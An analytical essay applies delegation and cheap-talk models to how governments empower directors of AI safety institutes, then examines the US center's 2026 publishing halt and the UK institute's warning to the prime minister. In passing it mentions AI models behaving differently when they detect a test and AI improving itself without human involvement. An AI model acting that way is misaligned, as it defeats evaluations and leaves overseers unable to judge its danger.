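An appointer who ignores the director does best by always choosing *y* = 1/2. The expected loss is then the variance of *θ*, 1/12 (about 0.083). An appointer who lets the director decide everything gets a response that is too strict by *b*, and loses *b*². Full delegation is therefore better than ignoring the director when *b*² < 1/12, or when the bias *b* is below about 0.29.

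This already gives a crude version of the ally principle. With a bias of 0.1, the appointer's loss from full delegation is 0.010, about an eighth of the loss from deciding without information. With a bias of 0.3, the loss from full delegation is 0.090, and the appointer would do slightly better by guessing.

### A ceiling on strictness

The appointer can also delegate part of the decision. Suppose the director may choose any strictness up to a ceiling *c*. When *θ* is below *c* − *b*, the director picks *θ* + *b* and the appointer loses *b*². When *θ* is higher, the director would like to exceed the ceiling, settles for *c*, and the appointer loses (*c* − *θ*)². Adding the two parts gives the expected loss:

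*L*(*c*) = *b*²(*c* − *b*) + [(1 − *c*)³ + *b*³]/3.

Raising the ceiling slightly changes this loss at the rate *b*² − (1 − *c*)², which is zero when *c* = 1 − *b*. Putting that value back into the formula gives

*b*²(1 − 2*b*) + (2/3)*b*³ = *b*² − (4/3)*b*³.

For a bias of 0.1, the best ceiling is 0.9, which reduces the appointer's loss from 0.010 to about 0.009. For a bias of 0.3, the best ceiling is 0.7, and the loss falls from 0.090 to 0.054, so it is still worth giving some authority to a director who should not have full authority. For a bias of 0.5, the best ceiling is 0.5. The director then chooses 0.5 for every AI model, and the appointer gains nothing from the director's knowledge. Goltsman and colleagues proved that no other rule, even one that responds partly at random, does better for the appointer.

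A director who is less cautious than the appointer wants *θ* − *b* and should get a floor instead of a cap. By symmetry, the best floor is *b*, and the appointer's loss is the same as with the best cap. The appointer might, for example, require a minimum set of tests and a written caution for every new AI model. An appointer who knows the size of the bias but not its direction can set both limits without losing anything. With a bias of 0.2, the director may choose anything from 0.2 to 0.8. The floor doesn't restrict a strict director, who never wants to go below 0.2, and the cap doesn't restrict a lenient one, who never wants to go above 0.8.

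In practice, a ceiling might let the director publish technical findings and advise caution, but require the minister's approval for a public call to stop a release. This looks alarming because it restrains the director only over the most dangerous models. However, having the director refer those cases to the minister helps only if the minister can get more evidence, for example from an allied institute. With a bias of 0.1, a director at the ceiling reveals only that *θ* is between 0.8 and 1. Without more evidence, the minister's best guess is then 0.9, the same as the ceiling.

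The squared loss also gives equal weight to overreactions and underreactions of the same size. If the appointer thinks underreacting is four times as bad, the best ceiling rises to 1 − *b*/2, or 0.95 for a bias of 0.1, so appointers who fear missed dangers should restrain strict directors less.

Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal Delegation*, studied more general preferences and beliefs and found that a single permitted range is best when the two sides' preferences are close enough. Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, let danger take only a limited number of values instead of varying along a smooth scale, and found that the best rules then have a different structure.

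A short list of standard warning levels could make small disagreements between a director and the appointer harmless, provided that real dangers fall into distinct classes. Suppose danger can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and the director must choose one of five matching responses. A director with a bias of 0.1 who sees a danger of 0.5 would prefer a response of 0.6, but the nearest permitted response is 0.5, which is what the appointer wants. Any bias below 0.125 likewise has no effect.

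### When the bias is uncertain

An appointer rarely knows *b*. Suppose it is 0.1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0.5, and the appointer must set one ceiling before finding out. Averaging the earlier condition over the two possibilities gives E[*b*²] = (1 − *c*)², where E[*b*²] is the average of the squared bias. The best ceiling is therefore

*c* = 1 − √E[*b*²], with E[*b*²] = 0.01*p* + 0.25(1 − *p*).

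The table uses the probabilities from the earlier screening example.

| Probability that the bias is only 0.1 | Best ceiling | Appointer's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (no screening) | 0.64 | 0.057 |
| 0.60 (passed interview) | 0.67 | 0.049 |
| 0.82 (passed record check) | 0.77 | 0.029 |
| 1.00 (certainty) | 0.90 | 0.009 |

Better screening therefore justifies more discretion, while uncertainty about the director's bias itself reduces it. At *p* = 0.50, the average bias is 0.3. An appointer who knew the bias was exactly 0.3 would set a ceiling of 0.70, but one who didn't know would set it at 0.64, because squaring gives extra weight to the worse possibility.

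When the appointer doesn't know a director's bias, even a director who deserves trust gets less authority. With a ceiling of 0.64, a director whose bias is only 0.1 reaches the ceiling on 46 percent of AI models. If the appointer knew the bias, the director would be constrained on only 20 percent. A well-aligned candidate therefore has a reason to welcome thorough screening.

But most of the benefit of screening comes from getting a better director. If the appointer's confidence rises from 0.50 to 0.82 but the ceiling stays at 0.64, the expected loss still falls from 0.057 to 0.034. Raising the ceiling to 0.77 only lowers it to 0.029. A minister who screens carefully but doesn't loosen the old rules therefore loses only about a sixth of the gain.

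The effect on discretion also depends on how biased the worse candidates are. If their bias were 0.3 instead of 0.5, the same improvement in screening would raise the ceiling only from 0.78 to 0.84. A government whose shortlisted candidates mostly agree with it therefore loses little by skipping some of the checks.

### Rules for a director whose bias is unknown

In 1995, the economist Mark Armstrong studied an agent whose preferences are uncertain. According to Frankel's *Aligned Delegation* (2011), Armstrong considered only rules that give every type of agent the same permitted range, and examined how the limits of that range should change. This leaves open whether the appointer could do better by offering a candidate several sets of terms and seeing which one the candidate picks.

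Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation under Unknown Bias*, showed that such a menu doesn't help if the appointer's loss grows at least as fast as the square of the error. The best arrangement is then a single ceiling for everyone. Tanner also proved that this ceiling never rises when larger biases become more likely.

An appointer would like to reserve the higher ceiling for less biased candidates, but more biased candidates want it more. Tanner's solution is to remove the middle of the range that has the higher ceiling. At an AI institute, one set of terms might let the director issue either a clean report or a severe warning, but nothing in between. The other might allow only moderate warnings, with a slightly lower maximum. A very strict candidate has little use for clean reports and hates having to issue one when a moderate warning is unavailable, so that candidate takes the moderate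 terms. A less biased candidate values clean reports enough to accept the gap, and so chooses the terms with the more extreme options.

The gap harms the appointer by making the director's errors more spread out. Tanner found that the menu's benefit outweighs this harm only when the loss grows more slowly than the square of the error and the possible biases are below 0.5. With AI, the largest errors could be disastrous, so an appointer's loss probably grows at least as fast as the square. If so, the appointer can't usefully learn a candidate's preferences by offering a choice of terms, and has to rely on the evidence from screening.

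Frankel's solution makes the director's bias irrelevant by linking many decisions. A school that doesn't know whether a teacher is a harsh grader can fix the class average and let the teacher decide who gets which grade. A teacher who wants to lower every grade equally then can't, and has no reason to misrank the students. Frankel proved that when the bias is constant but unknown, and losses grow with the square of the error, fixing the average gives the appointer the best protection against the worst possible director.

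Suppose a director must respond to ten AI models, and the strictness of the responses must average 0.5. The director's bias cancels out, and the only error left is the gap between 0.5 and the true average danger of the ten models. If the dangers are independent, the expected loss is 1/120 per model, or about 0.008. That is slightly lower than the loss under the best ceiling for a director with a known bias of 0.1, even though the appointer here knows nothing about the director's bias.

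Unlike students in a class, AI models arrive one at a time, and their dangers tend to rise together because developers adopt the same methods. If the dangers of any two models had a correlation of 0.5, the loss would be about 0.046, more than five times as high. A budget would also do the most harm in a year when every new model was dangerous, since the director would have to be lenient with some of them. A safer use of Frankel's idea would be to ask the director to rank models by danger and let the appointer decide what to do about each, because directors can agree on a ranking even if they differ in strictness.

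An appointer can also vary authority by task. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, asked when a person should delegate to an AI system, but much of their reasoning also applies to human agents. They proved that delegating every possible decision requires almost perfect agreement on values. Delegating a particular kind of decision can be sensible with much less agreement, if the agent is better informed or can do things the person can't. A minister might leave the design of cyber tests to a director but keep authority over public statements about the risk of losing control of AI.

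In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) studied a designer who delegates risky decisions about individual people to an AI that may have the wrong goals. A cautious designer first delegates decisions about the people whose outcomes are most uncertain, and must accept more risk to delegate more predictable cases. By analogy, a wary minister would first defer to the director on the AI models that outsiders find hardest to judge, because the minister's own guess is least useful there.

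### Advice instead of authority

The British and American institutes can't stop a release, so their directors mostly advise. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a better-informed adviser whose preferences differ somewhat from the listener's and whose advice the listener can't check. In equilibrium the adviser reports only a range that contains the truth, and the advice is more informative when the two have more similar preferences.

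Precise reports fail because the minister can't take them at face value. If the minister believed every number, a director with a bias of 0.1 would add 0.1 to each. The minister would learn to subtract it, so the director would add more. Vague reports still work because the director can't exaggerate slightly, and a large exaggeration would produce a stricter response than even the director wants.

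With a bias of 0.1, the director and minister can do no better than two messages, such as "low danger" and "high danger". *A Numerical Analysis of Strategic Information Acquisition and Transmission* (Argenziano, Squintani and Severinov, 2011) restates the rule that each message's range must be longer than the one below it by four times the bias, which is 0.4 here. "Low" therefore covers 0 to 0.3 and "high" covers 0.3 to 1. The minister responds with the middle of the range, 0.15 or 0.65. A director who sees a danger of exactly 0.3 would like a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both, and so has no reason to move the boundary.

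The minister's expected loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. This is much lower than the 0.083 expected from deciding without advice, but about three times the 0.010 expected from full delegation to the same director. If the director's bias is above 0.25, no useful advice is possible. The table gives the appointer's expected loss under each arrangement.

| Bias | Advice only | Full delegation | Delegation with the best ceiling |
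|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that a principal should generally delegate to a better-informed agent instead of asking for advice, unless their conflict of interest is large compared with the principal's uncertainty. He also found that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off, because an agent who could be vetoed chooses proposals that will be approved, which hides some of what the agent knows. A minister who insists on approving every report before publication may therefore learn less from the institute.

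On this reasoning, governments that trust their directors should give them more than an advisory role, but there are good reasons why they might not. Ministers know things that directors don't, such as what an ally has said in private or how a delay would affect the economy, and in some versions of the model a decision-maker with private information does better to ask for advice than to delegate. If a minister makes the decision, voters can also remove the person responsible for a bad one, which they can't do with a director.

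Institutes' advice is also better than cheap talk because other people can check part of it. If a director reports that an AI model completed a simulated cyberattack in eight of ten attempts, another institute or the developer can repeat the test. The director's judgment about what the result means for the public is much harder to check. When the prime minister received the British directors' warning in November 2026, he had to judge how cautious they were in order to interpret it. If he thought they were far more cautious than he was, he would have had little reason to change his policy.

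Trust matters even at an institute without legal powers, because a minister who distrusts the director learns less from the same report. Directors of such institutes also have some authority over what to test, what to publish and whom to warn, and a minister can give or withhold each of these separately.

Argenziano and colleagues offer an argument for keeping directors in an advisory role. In their model, the expert must pay for each test. The decision-maker can threaten to ignore an expert who has run too few tests, but loses that threat by delegating the decision. In their calculations, advice was best when the expert's bias was small, delegation was best only for a fairly narrow range of medium biases, and doing the research alone was best for the decision-maker when the bias was large. Ministers can't run their own evaluations, but they can make it clear that a thin report won't influence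 them.

### Do people delegate this way?

*Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) tested these ideas in a laboratory. A "manager" had to choose one of three projects, but only a "worker" knew which of four situations they were in. In three of the situations, both preferred the same project. In the fourth, the manager's favorite was the worker's least favorite. The manager could either hear the worker's advice and then decide, or let the worker choose among the projects the manager allowed. The researchers varied how likely the fourth situation was.

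In theory, a manager who delegates should allow all three projects if the chance of agreement with the worker is above 70 percent, remove one if it is between about 52 and 70 percent, and otherwise leave the worker no choice. Managers who delegated did set tighter limits when agreement was less likely. But whether managers delegated at all showed no clear relationship with the chance of agreement, and many preferred to keep control and ask for advice. Asking for advice worked better than the simplest theory predicted, because workers mostly told the truth when their interests matched the manager's and misled mainly when they didn't.

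The experiment partly supports the ally principle. Trust affected how much freedom managers gave, but did not reliably affect whether they gave any. Similarly, a government might limit its institute to an advisory role whoever runs it, but give more freedom within that role to a director it trusts.

Evidence from real governments is mixed too. *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure* (Jo, 2010) reviews attempts to test the principle on legislatures. Researchers have no good measure of agencies' preferences, so they usually ask whether legislatures delegate more when the same party controls both the legislature and the executive. David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran found that the US Congress did. Craig Volden found no such pattern in how American states ran a welfare program from 1935 to 1996.

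Jo also points to a model by John Huber and Nolan McCarty in which one half of the principle can hold without the other. When agencies are bad at carrying out policy, a legislature may have to give a more distant agent more discretion, yet it would still prefer to have hired the closer one. Giving a closely matched director narrow powers is therefore not proof of distrust.

### Appointers who want someone stricter

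Kenneth Rogoff's *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985) gives a reason to appoint someone who disagrees with you. Governments want low inflation, but once employers and unions have set wages, a little unexpected inflation would raise employment. Employers and unions foresee that the government will be tempted to allow it, so they agree on higher wages, and inflation rises without raising employment. Rogoff showed that a government can do better by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does but still cares about unemployment.

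A minister responsible for AI could face a similar temptation. In January the minister sincerely wants every response to match the danger. In June a leading company is about to launch a product, delay looks expensive, and the minister would accept a response that is 0.15 too lenient. Developers who expect this will spend less on safeguards. A director who shares the minister's views in June will also be 0.15 too lenient, a loss of 0.15², or about 0.023, while a director who is 0.15 stricter than the minister in June will choose the response the minister wanted in January.

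This is still broadly consistent with the ally principle, since the stricter director shares the minister's more considered judgment. But the appointment would work only if the minister couldn't overrule or replace the director in June. Central bankers often have long fixed terms and legal independence, whereas the heads of the US center have been easy to remove. If the director lacked such protection, developers would expect the minister to give way and would have no reason to take the director seriously.

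Anthony Bertelli and Sven Feldmann's *Strategic Appointments* (2007) gives a different reason, which is that organized interests bargain with the agency after an appointment and pull its policy toward what they want. A president who foresees this chooses someone who leans the other way, so that the final policy is the one the president wanted.

AI companies can influence an institute by controlling its access to models. Suppose the final response gives three-quarters of the weight to the director's view and a quarter to that of the companies, which want a response 0.3 more lenient than the minister does. If the director agrees with the minister, the response will be 0.075 more lenient than the minister wants. A director who is 0.1 stricter than the minister exactly offsets this leniency, because 0.75 × 0.1 equals 0.25 × 0.3.

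This works only if the appointer estimates the pressure correctly. If the companies turn out to have no influence on the director, the whole bias of 0.1 remains. Pressure can also come from the other side, for example from campaigners or security officials who want stricter treatment of foreign models. Still, inferring a minister's own views from their appointee is risky, because a moderate minister who expects heavy lobbying may deliberately choose a strict director.

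### The director's staff

The delegation model treats an institute as one person. Jo studied an agency in which a subordinate makes the first decision and a boss can change it, but doing so takes time and effort. The boss therefore leaves a decision in place when the disagreement is small. A subordinate who knows this follows their own preference as far as they can without prompting the boss to correct them.

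Suppose a minister appoints a director who shares the minister's preferences exactly, but the technical staff want responses that are 0.3 stricter. If the director accepts proposals up to 0.1 away from their own preference, the staff will propose responses that are 0.1 too strict for the minister, and the director will approve them. If the director were 0.1 less strict than the minister and had the same tolerance, the staff would propose exactly what the minister wants. In Jo's model, the best director is therefore usually someone who leans away from the staff, rather than someone who shares the minister's preferences.

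Many people join AI institutes because they worry about AI, so a minister might appoint a less worried director to offset the staff's views. An outsider could mistake that appointment for a sign that the minister doesn't care about safety. If an institute's staff mostly come from industry or expect to go there, the minister might instead appoint a director who is more worried than they are.

The argument is weaker for a small, young institute than for an old ministry. Jo assumed that the boss can't easily change the staff, as in a permanent civil service. A director who hires most of the technical team can choose people who share their views. Overruling a colleague is also easier in an office of a few dozen people, and the easier it is, the closer the best director comes to being an ally.

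Fear of dismissal can also discourage a director from delegating to staff. Lindsey Gailmard's *Reputation and Accountability* (2024) models a president who isn't sure how expert an appointee is. An appointee who wants to keep the job may avoid leaving decisions to better-informed staff, since asking for help looks like ignorance. In the model, less expert appointees who agree with the president are more tempted to do this, so a president can gain by choosing someone less closely aligned. An appointer could reduce the temptation for a director without a technical background by saying in advance that deferring to the scientists is part of the job.

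### Who takes the trouble to find out

The basic model also assumes that the director already knows *θ*, but finding it out takes effort. Sean Gailmard and John Patty, in *Slackers and Zealots* (2007), distinguish officials who care about policy from those who don't. Only officials who care will do the work of becoming experts, and only if they expect to be allowed to use what they learn. A legislature that wants expertise therefore has to give discretion and job security to people with strong views.

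In the model, a committed expert can be a better choice than an indifferent official, even with a substantial bias. An indifferent official who learns nothing does no better than a guess, which gives a loss of 0.083. With the best ceiling, the loss is 0.029 for a committed expert who is 0.2 too strict and 0.075 for one who is 0.4 too strict. But a tight ceiling can weaken a director's incentive to investigate. A director with a bias of 0.4 and a ceiling of 0.6 will choose 0.6 whenever the danger is above 0.2, and so has little reason to find out whether it is 0.3 or 0.9. The appointer may need to set the ceiling higher than is optimal in the basic model to preserve that incentive.

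People also become experts for money or professional standing, and many AI researchers acquire their skills before a government approaches them, so an appointer may find someone who is both expert and fairly neutral. But AI tests can be out of date within months, and such a director may not care enough to keep up.

Ian Ball and Xin Gao's *Benefiting from bias* supports part of Gailmard and Patty's argument. It shows that, under certain conditions, an appointer does better with a slightly biased agent than an unbiased one, because the biased agent puts more effort into learning. The best rule in their model sets a ceiling on the agent's responses and forbids any close to the one the agent would have chosen without research. An institute could copy the second restriction by refusing to accept "moderate concern" as a conclusion unless the director can show which tests support it.

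A director who shares the appointer's beliefs may also be a poor choice. Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues (2022), in *Optimally Biased Expertise*, studied agents who choose what information to gather. Those who begin with a favorite option tend to look for evidence that confirms it. An appointer therefore gains by hiring someone more undecided at the start, even if the appointer leans toward one answer. For example, a minister who thinks most AI models are safe should prefer an unsure director to one who agrees. The benefit applies only to small differences in belief, and the result doesn't cover how a candidate weighs a missed danger against a needless delay.

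Even a hard-working director may fail to discover the danger, especially if an AI model behaves differently when it detects a test. Let *t* be the probability that testing reveals *θ*. A director who learns nothing will choose 1/2 + *b*, so full delegation has an expected loss of *b*² + (1 − *t*)/12. Full delegation is better than a guess only if *b* is below √(*t*/12). That limit is still 0.29 if tests always work, but it falls to 0.20 if they work half the time and 0.14 if they work a quarter of the time.

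Weak tests make an appointer less tolerant of bias, because the director has less knowledge to offset it. They also change the shape of the best rule. Semenov (2012), in *Delegation to a potentially uninformed agent*, found that the permitted range can have a gap when the agent may know nothing and the bias is small or medium. A government that doesn't yet know how good its tests are should be cautious about copying a simple ceiling from the basic model.

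### When someone else grants the powers

So far we have assumed that one appointer both chooses the director and sets the director's authority. In the United States these powers are partly separate, since the executive branch picks the head of the US center, while Congress could give the center a legal basis, duties and a proper budget. McCarty's *The Appointments Dilemma* (2004) analyzes this kind of split. A president who is free to appoint a close ally will do so. Congress foresees this and grants the agency less authority and money, which can leave both Congress and the president worse off than if the president had chosen someone more moderate.

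Suppose the president wants responses 0.4 more lenient than Congress does, and Congress can either grant full authority or impose a fixed response of 0.5. If the president appoints an ally who shares this preference, Congress imposes the fixed response, because it loses 0.083 that way and would lose 0.160 by granting authority. The president then loses 0.243. If the president instead appoints someone only 0.25 more lenient than Congress, Congress grants authority because doing so reduces its loss to 0.063, and the president's loss falls to 0.023.

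Congress could also take a middle course, giving the president's ally some authority but setting a floor on strictness, such as a list of tests that the center must perform. The president still does better by choosing the more moderate director. If Congress sets the floor it likes best, the president loses about 0.10 with that director and about 0.17 with an ally.

Making the compromise last is harder, because Congress knows that once it has granted the powers, the president would like to replace the moderate with an ally. A fixed term would help, as would limits on dismissal or a requirement for Senate confirmation, both of which the US center's director lacks. Trust in a particular director therefore gives members of Congress little reason to grant the center more power, because someone else could be using it within a few months.

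## What happened to the institutes' authority in the United States and Britain

Under the ally principle, an institute should gain discretion when its appointer installs a trusted director and lose it when the appointer comes to doubt the director. Both institutes changed directors in 2026. What the US center could publish also changed that year, as did how closely the British prime minister listened to the UK institute. The American changes fit the principle badly, because the US center lost most of its authority after the White House had removed Collin Burns and the Commerce Department had replaced him with Chris Fall, who had already served Trump.

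### The June order and the halt in publication

In October 2025 the Trump administration was still using the center's reports as publicity. The center had compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, and found that the Chinese models lagged in performance, cost and security. "The report is clear that American AI dominates," Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The president's AI Action Plan had required the center to publish such evaluations.

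Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026 gave the main jobs to other agencies. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) were to design the voluntary testing framework and only had to consult the Commerce Department. The White House left Commerce off the list of offices to consult about which models the framework covers.

Trump had refused to sign an earlier draft in May. According to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), that draft would have had officials consult NIST's director directly, while the signed order has them consult the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director. The change was small, but it put another political appointee between the center and the people writing the framework.

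About a week after the signing, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, said that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials had told the center to stop publishing model assessments while the government carried out the order. The center continued to test models internally. White House officials had also made it take down a May announcement of its new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

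Later in June, Lutnick put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The center seems to have tested the technology days before Anthropic took the models offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what they could do. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* said the tests had little influence on the decision, and described a struggle among cabinet members, White House aides and business leaders. Lutnick came out of it stronger, and Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* called it his moment. The Commerce Department was therefore gaining influence over AI that month, even as its testing center lost some.

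### Gold Eagle, the Force and the White House office

On July 14 the White House launched Gold Eagle, the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse that the June order had called for. CNN's *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) described it as a joint project of the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon. NDTV also listed Commerce as a participant but noted that the center was absent.

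That absence may not mean much, because Gold Eagle coordinates finding and patching flaws in ordinary software, whereas the center tests AI models. Still, the center measures how well models find such flaws, and those measurements would have been useful to the project.

A bigger threat appeared three days later, when Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering a new independent regulator to vet AI models, which could have taken over much of the center's work (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). But Transformer wrote that the center would reportedly play a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards. The White House finished the testing framework by its August deadline but did not publish it, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*, so outsiders couldn't check what role the center had.

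ABC News reported that members of Congress began asking in August why the center's reports had stopped. They had reason to expect a slow reply. In October Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, complained that the Commerce Department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years. House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026) covers the department's conduct generally and does not mention the center.

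Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4. Its four leaders are the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief and the government's personnel director, Scott Kupor. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force answers to Trump and his chief of staff but has no budget or statutory authority.

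A week later, Kupor said the government would not just wait for companies to report that they had done their work. He suggested that outside auditors could check them and that officials could verify the results. MeriTalk's account of the interview mentions no role for the center, although the center already checks companies' models. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) points out that CISA, another civilian agency, was also left out of the Force.

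By November, two former government officials had told the Associated Press anonymously that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This fits the earlier report that Lutnick had invited Cairncross and the president's science adviser to help manage the center.

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. An administration in a dispute with one company could also press for a harsh finding about that company's model. Outsiders would struggle to detect either kind of interference, because no published order sets out what the White House may ask for. The Commerce Department had also removed explicit bans on political interference from its scientific integrity policy in August, according to a letter from Senator Wyden's office (2026).

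Others thought that being closer to Trump could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. More prominence is plausible, but more money is less certain because Congress decides the center's budget. The Force has no budget even though it answers directly to the president. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, and they may be reluctant to increase funding for a center that looks like an arm of Trump's White House.

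### Why the American center lost ground

Distrust of the director is a weak explanation for the halt in publication, since the administration had chosen Fall less than two months earlier. The center also did not resume publishing when Arvind Raman, Trump's own appointee as head of NIST, took over in July, and it still had not in November. The ally principle could still hold if Fall was Lutnick's ally but not Cairncross's, or if the White House distrusted the staff, many of whom had joined under Biden. Both are possible, but the principle can explain almost any outcome if we can choose after the fact which appointer mattered and whom they distrusted.

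Secrecy explains more, because the June order had classified the government's cyber benchmarking and officials could reasonably have worried that public reports would help attackers. The Pentagon's weapons-testing office took its public reports offline the same summer. A defense official said that adversaries could use AI to assemble profiles of American weaknesses from the reports, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Critics suspected that the Pentagon wanted to escape scrutiny, since it had already cut the office's staff by about 74 percent.

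However, secrecy does not explain how broad the halt was or how long it lasted. The center's DeepSeek report had covered topics that would not help a hacker, such as prices and Chinese propaganda, yet officials stopped the model assessments altogether. The order allowed 60 days for designing the framework. If officials had wanted to pause publication only until the framework was ready, the center could have resumed publishing in August.

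Rivalry between offices would explain both. Some officials told the Journal that the order assigned work the center was already doing to a new group, and they saw the halt as a bid by Cairncross and his allies for more say over testing. A rival office would have little reason to stop the center's tests, which are useful to everyone, but it would have reason to stop public reports that give the center a reputation of its own. The main weakness of this explanation is that the accounts come from unnamed people, some of them unhappy with Cairncross, and officials who lose a policy argument often describe it as a power grab.

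The remaining explanations don't fit the timing of the halt or whom it affected. A change of government can't account for it, because the center had published under Trump for months. The quarrel with Anthropic may explain Burns's removal, but it doesn't explain why the halt covered every developer or why the deleted announcement was about three of Anthropic's competitors.

The center's funding was not shrinking either. Besides its $10 million appropriation, it had a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, which gave it about $15 million for 2026. The loan explains why Transformer put the British institute's funding at almost six times the center's, while the Associated Press put it at about eight times. In any case, publishing a finished report costs very little.

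The evidence therefore suggests some mixture of secrecy and rivalry, and the next few months may help to distinguish the two. If Cairncross now shares control of the center, he has less reason to see its reports as competition. If rivalry was the cause, the center should then resume publishing, at least when its reports suit the White House. If even harmless findings stay private, a general preference for secrecy becomes a more likely explanation.

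### The British institute and the prime minister

The UK institute had direct access to the prime minister before Andy Burnham took office in July 2026. Jade Leung, then its chief technology officer, became the prime minister's AI adviser in August 2025. According to the government's announcement, *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025), Leung reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary and divided the job between Downing Street and the institute.

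Burnham's government then added other channels, including the AI Taskforce, which Oliver Ilott, the institute's founding director, now leads from the prime minister's department. It also gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the Cabinet table, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*.

A taskforce between an institute and a prime minister can pass on the institute's advice or filter it. This one evidently didn't cut the institute off, because the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham themselves in late November. Besides the warnings quoted earlier, they wrote that the prospect of AI systems improving themselves without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". They also wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times.

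Burnham gave the institute more to do. 10 Downing Street announced that it will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and offer its expertise to other countries. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. These changes don't let the institute compel companies to do anything, but they give its directors a part in setting the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

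It is unclear whether Burnham did this because he trusted the directors. Their letter was probably not what first alarmed him, since it is dated Sunday, November 29, and he had questioned the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind about the risks the day before. Downing Street also mentioned conversations with the institute in the preceding days, so the directors may have already told him what they wrote in the letter.

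Meanwhile, a cyberattack had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline, and Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted it. According to the Financial Times, AI had seemed "largely peripheral" to him when he took office. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, in The Week, quotes commentators who gave several reasons for his change of heart. One credited both the attack and the letter, while another thought Downing Street needed to show it was in control of the issue.

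De Zoete and Burnikell had been in charge since August, but the institute's role grew only after the attack. Perhaps the attack made Burnham want advice, and trust in the institute then determined whose advice he took. If so, the ally principle explains part of what happened in Britain, but not the timing.

The published letter is also weak evidence that the directors can publish what they like. Burnham asked for its publication, and it supported his case for an international agreement. Lutnick was also willing to publicize the DeepSeek report. The British institute's routine publications are better evidence. In April it released its findings on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced the model, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. But the findings didn't embarrass the British government, so whether the directors can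 publish something ministers dislike remains largely untested.

### Should the British institute have legal powers?

The institute can't get a model that its developer won't share, even with a prime minister's trust. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute was still working with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week. That answered the charge that the institute was losing access in general, but not the report that Anthropic had withheld its model.

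Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, called the UK institute highly effective but warned that its way of working was under threat because it depended on the goodwill of the leading companies. They thought it had a chance to prove its value beyond those relationships. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described it as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grew.

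Narayan said in August that the government would consider a law requiring testing before release if it needed one, according to ITPro's *Reports*. He did not want to end up "obsessing only with the mechanism", and stressed that Britain's early access to models was unusual.

Talk of a law may help to keep the voluntary system going. Suppose, using invented figures, that sharing a model costs a company £2 million in staff time and the risk of leaks, and that compulsory testing would cost it £50 million. The company should share voluntarily if refusing would raise the chance of a law by more than 4 percentage points, since 2/50 is 0.04. Cooperation therefore seems to depend on companies believing that ministers might act. If several companies refuse access and no bill follows, the threat will stop working.

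A legal power would remove that dependence for models that companies want to sell in Britain, but it would have limits that better access to the prime minister can't fix. The leading developers are mostly American, and one could release a model in Britain later or not at all. The US government can also block access. Its June controls made Anthropic suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Read literally, that included the British institute's testers, and a British law could not have overridden it.

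Legal powers would also make the choice of director more important. An appointer might accept some disagreement with a director who only gives advice, but would want to know much more about one who could delay a product. So if powerful institutes have trusted directors, that may be partly because appointers screen more carefully for powerful posts, and not because the institutes were given powers once their directors were trusted.

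### What the comparison can and cannot show

| Kind of authority | US center in 2026 | UK institute in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Continued, but security agencies lead the new cyber framework | Continued, but Anthropic reportedly withheld a model |
| Publishing findings | Halted in June | Continued |
| Reaching the head of government | Reported informal line to a White House office | Letter to the prime minister and a role in G20 standards |
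| Legal power over developers | None | None |

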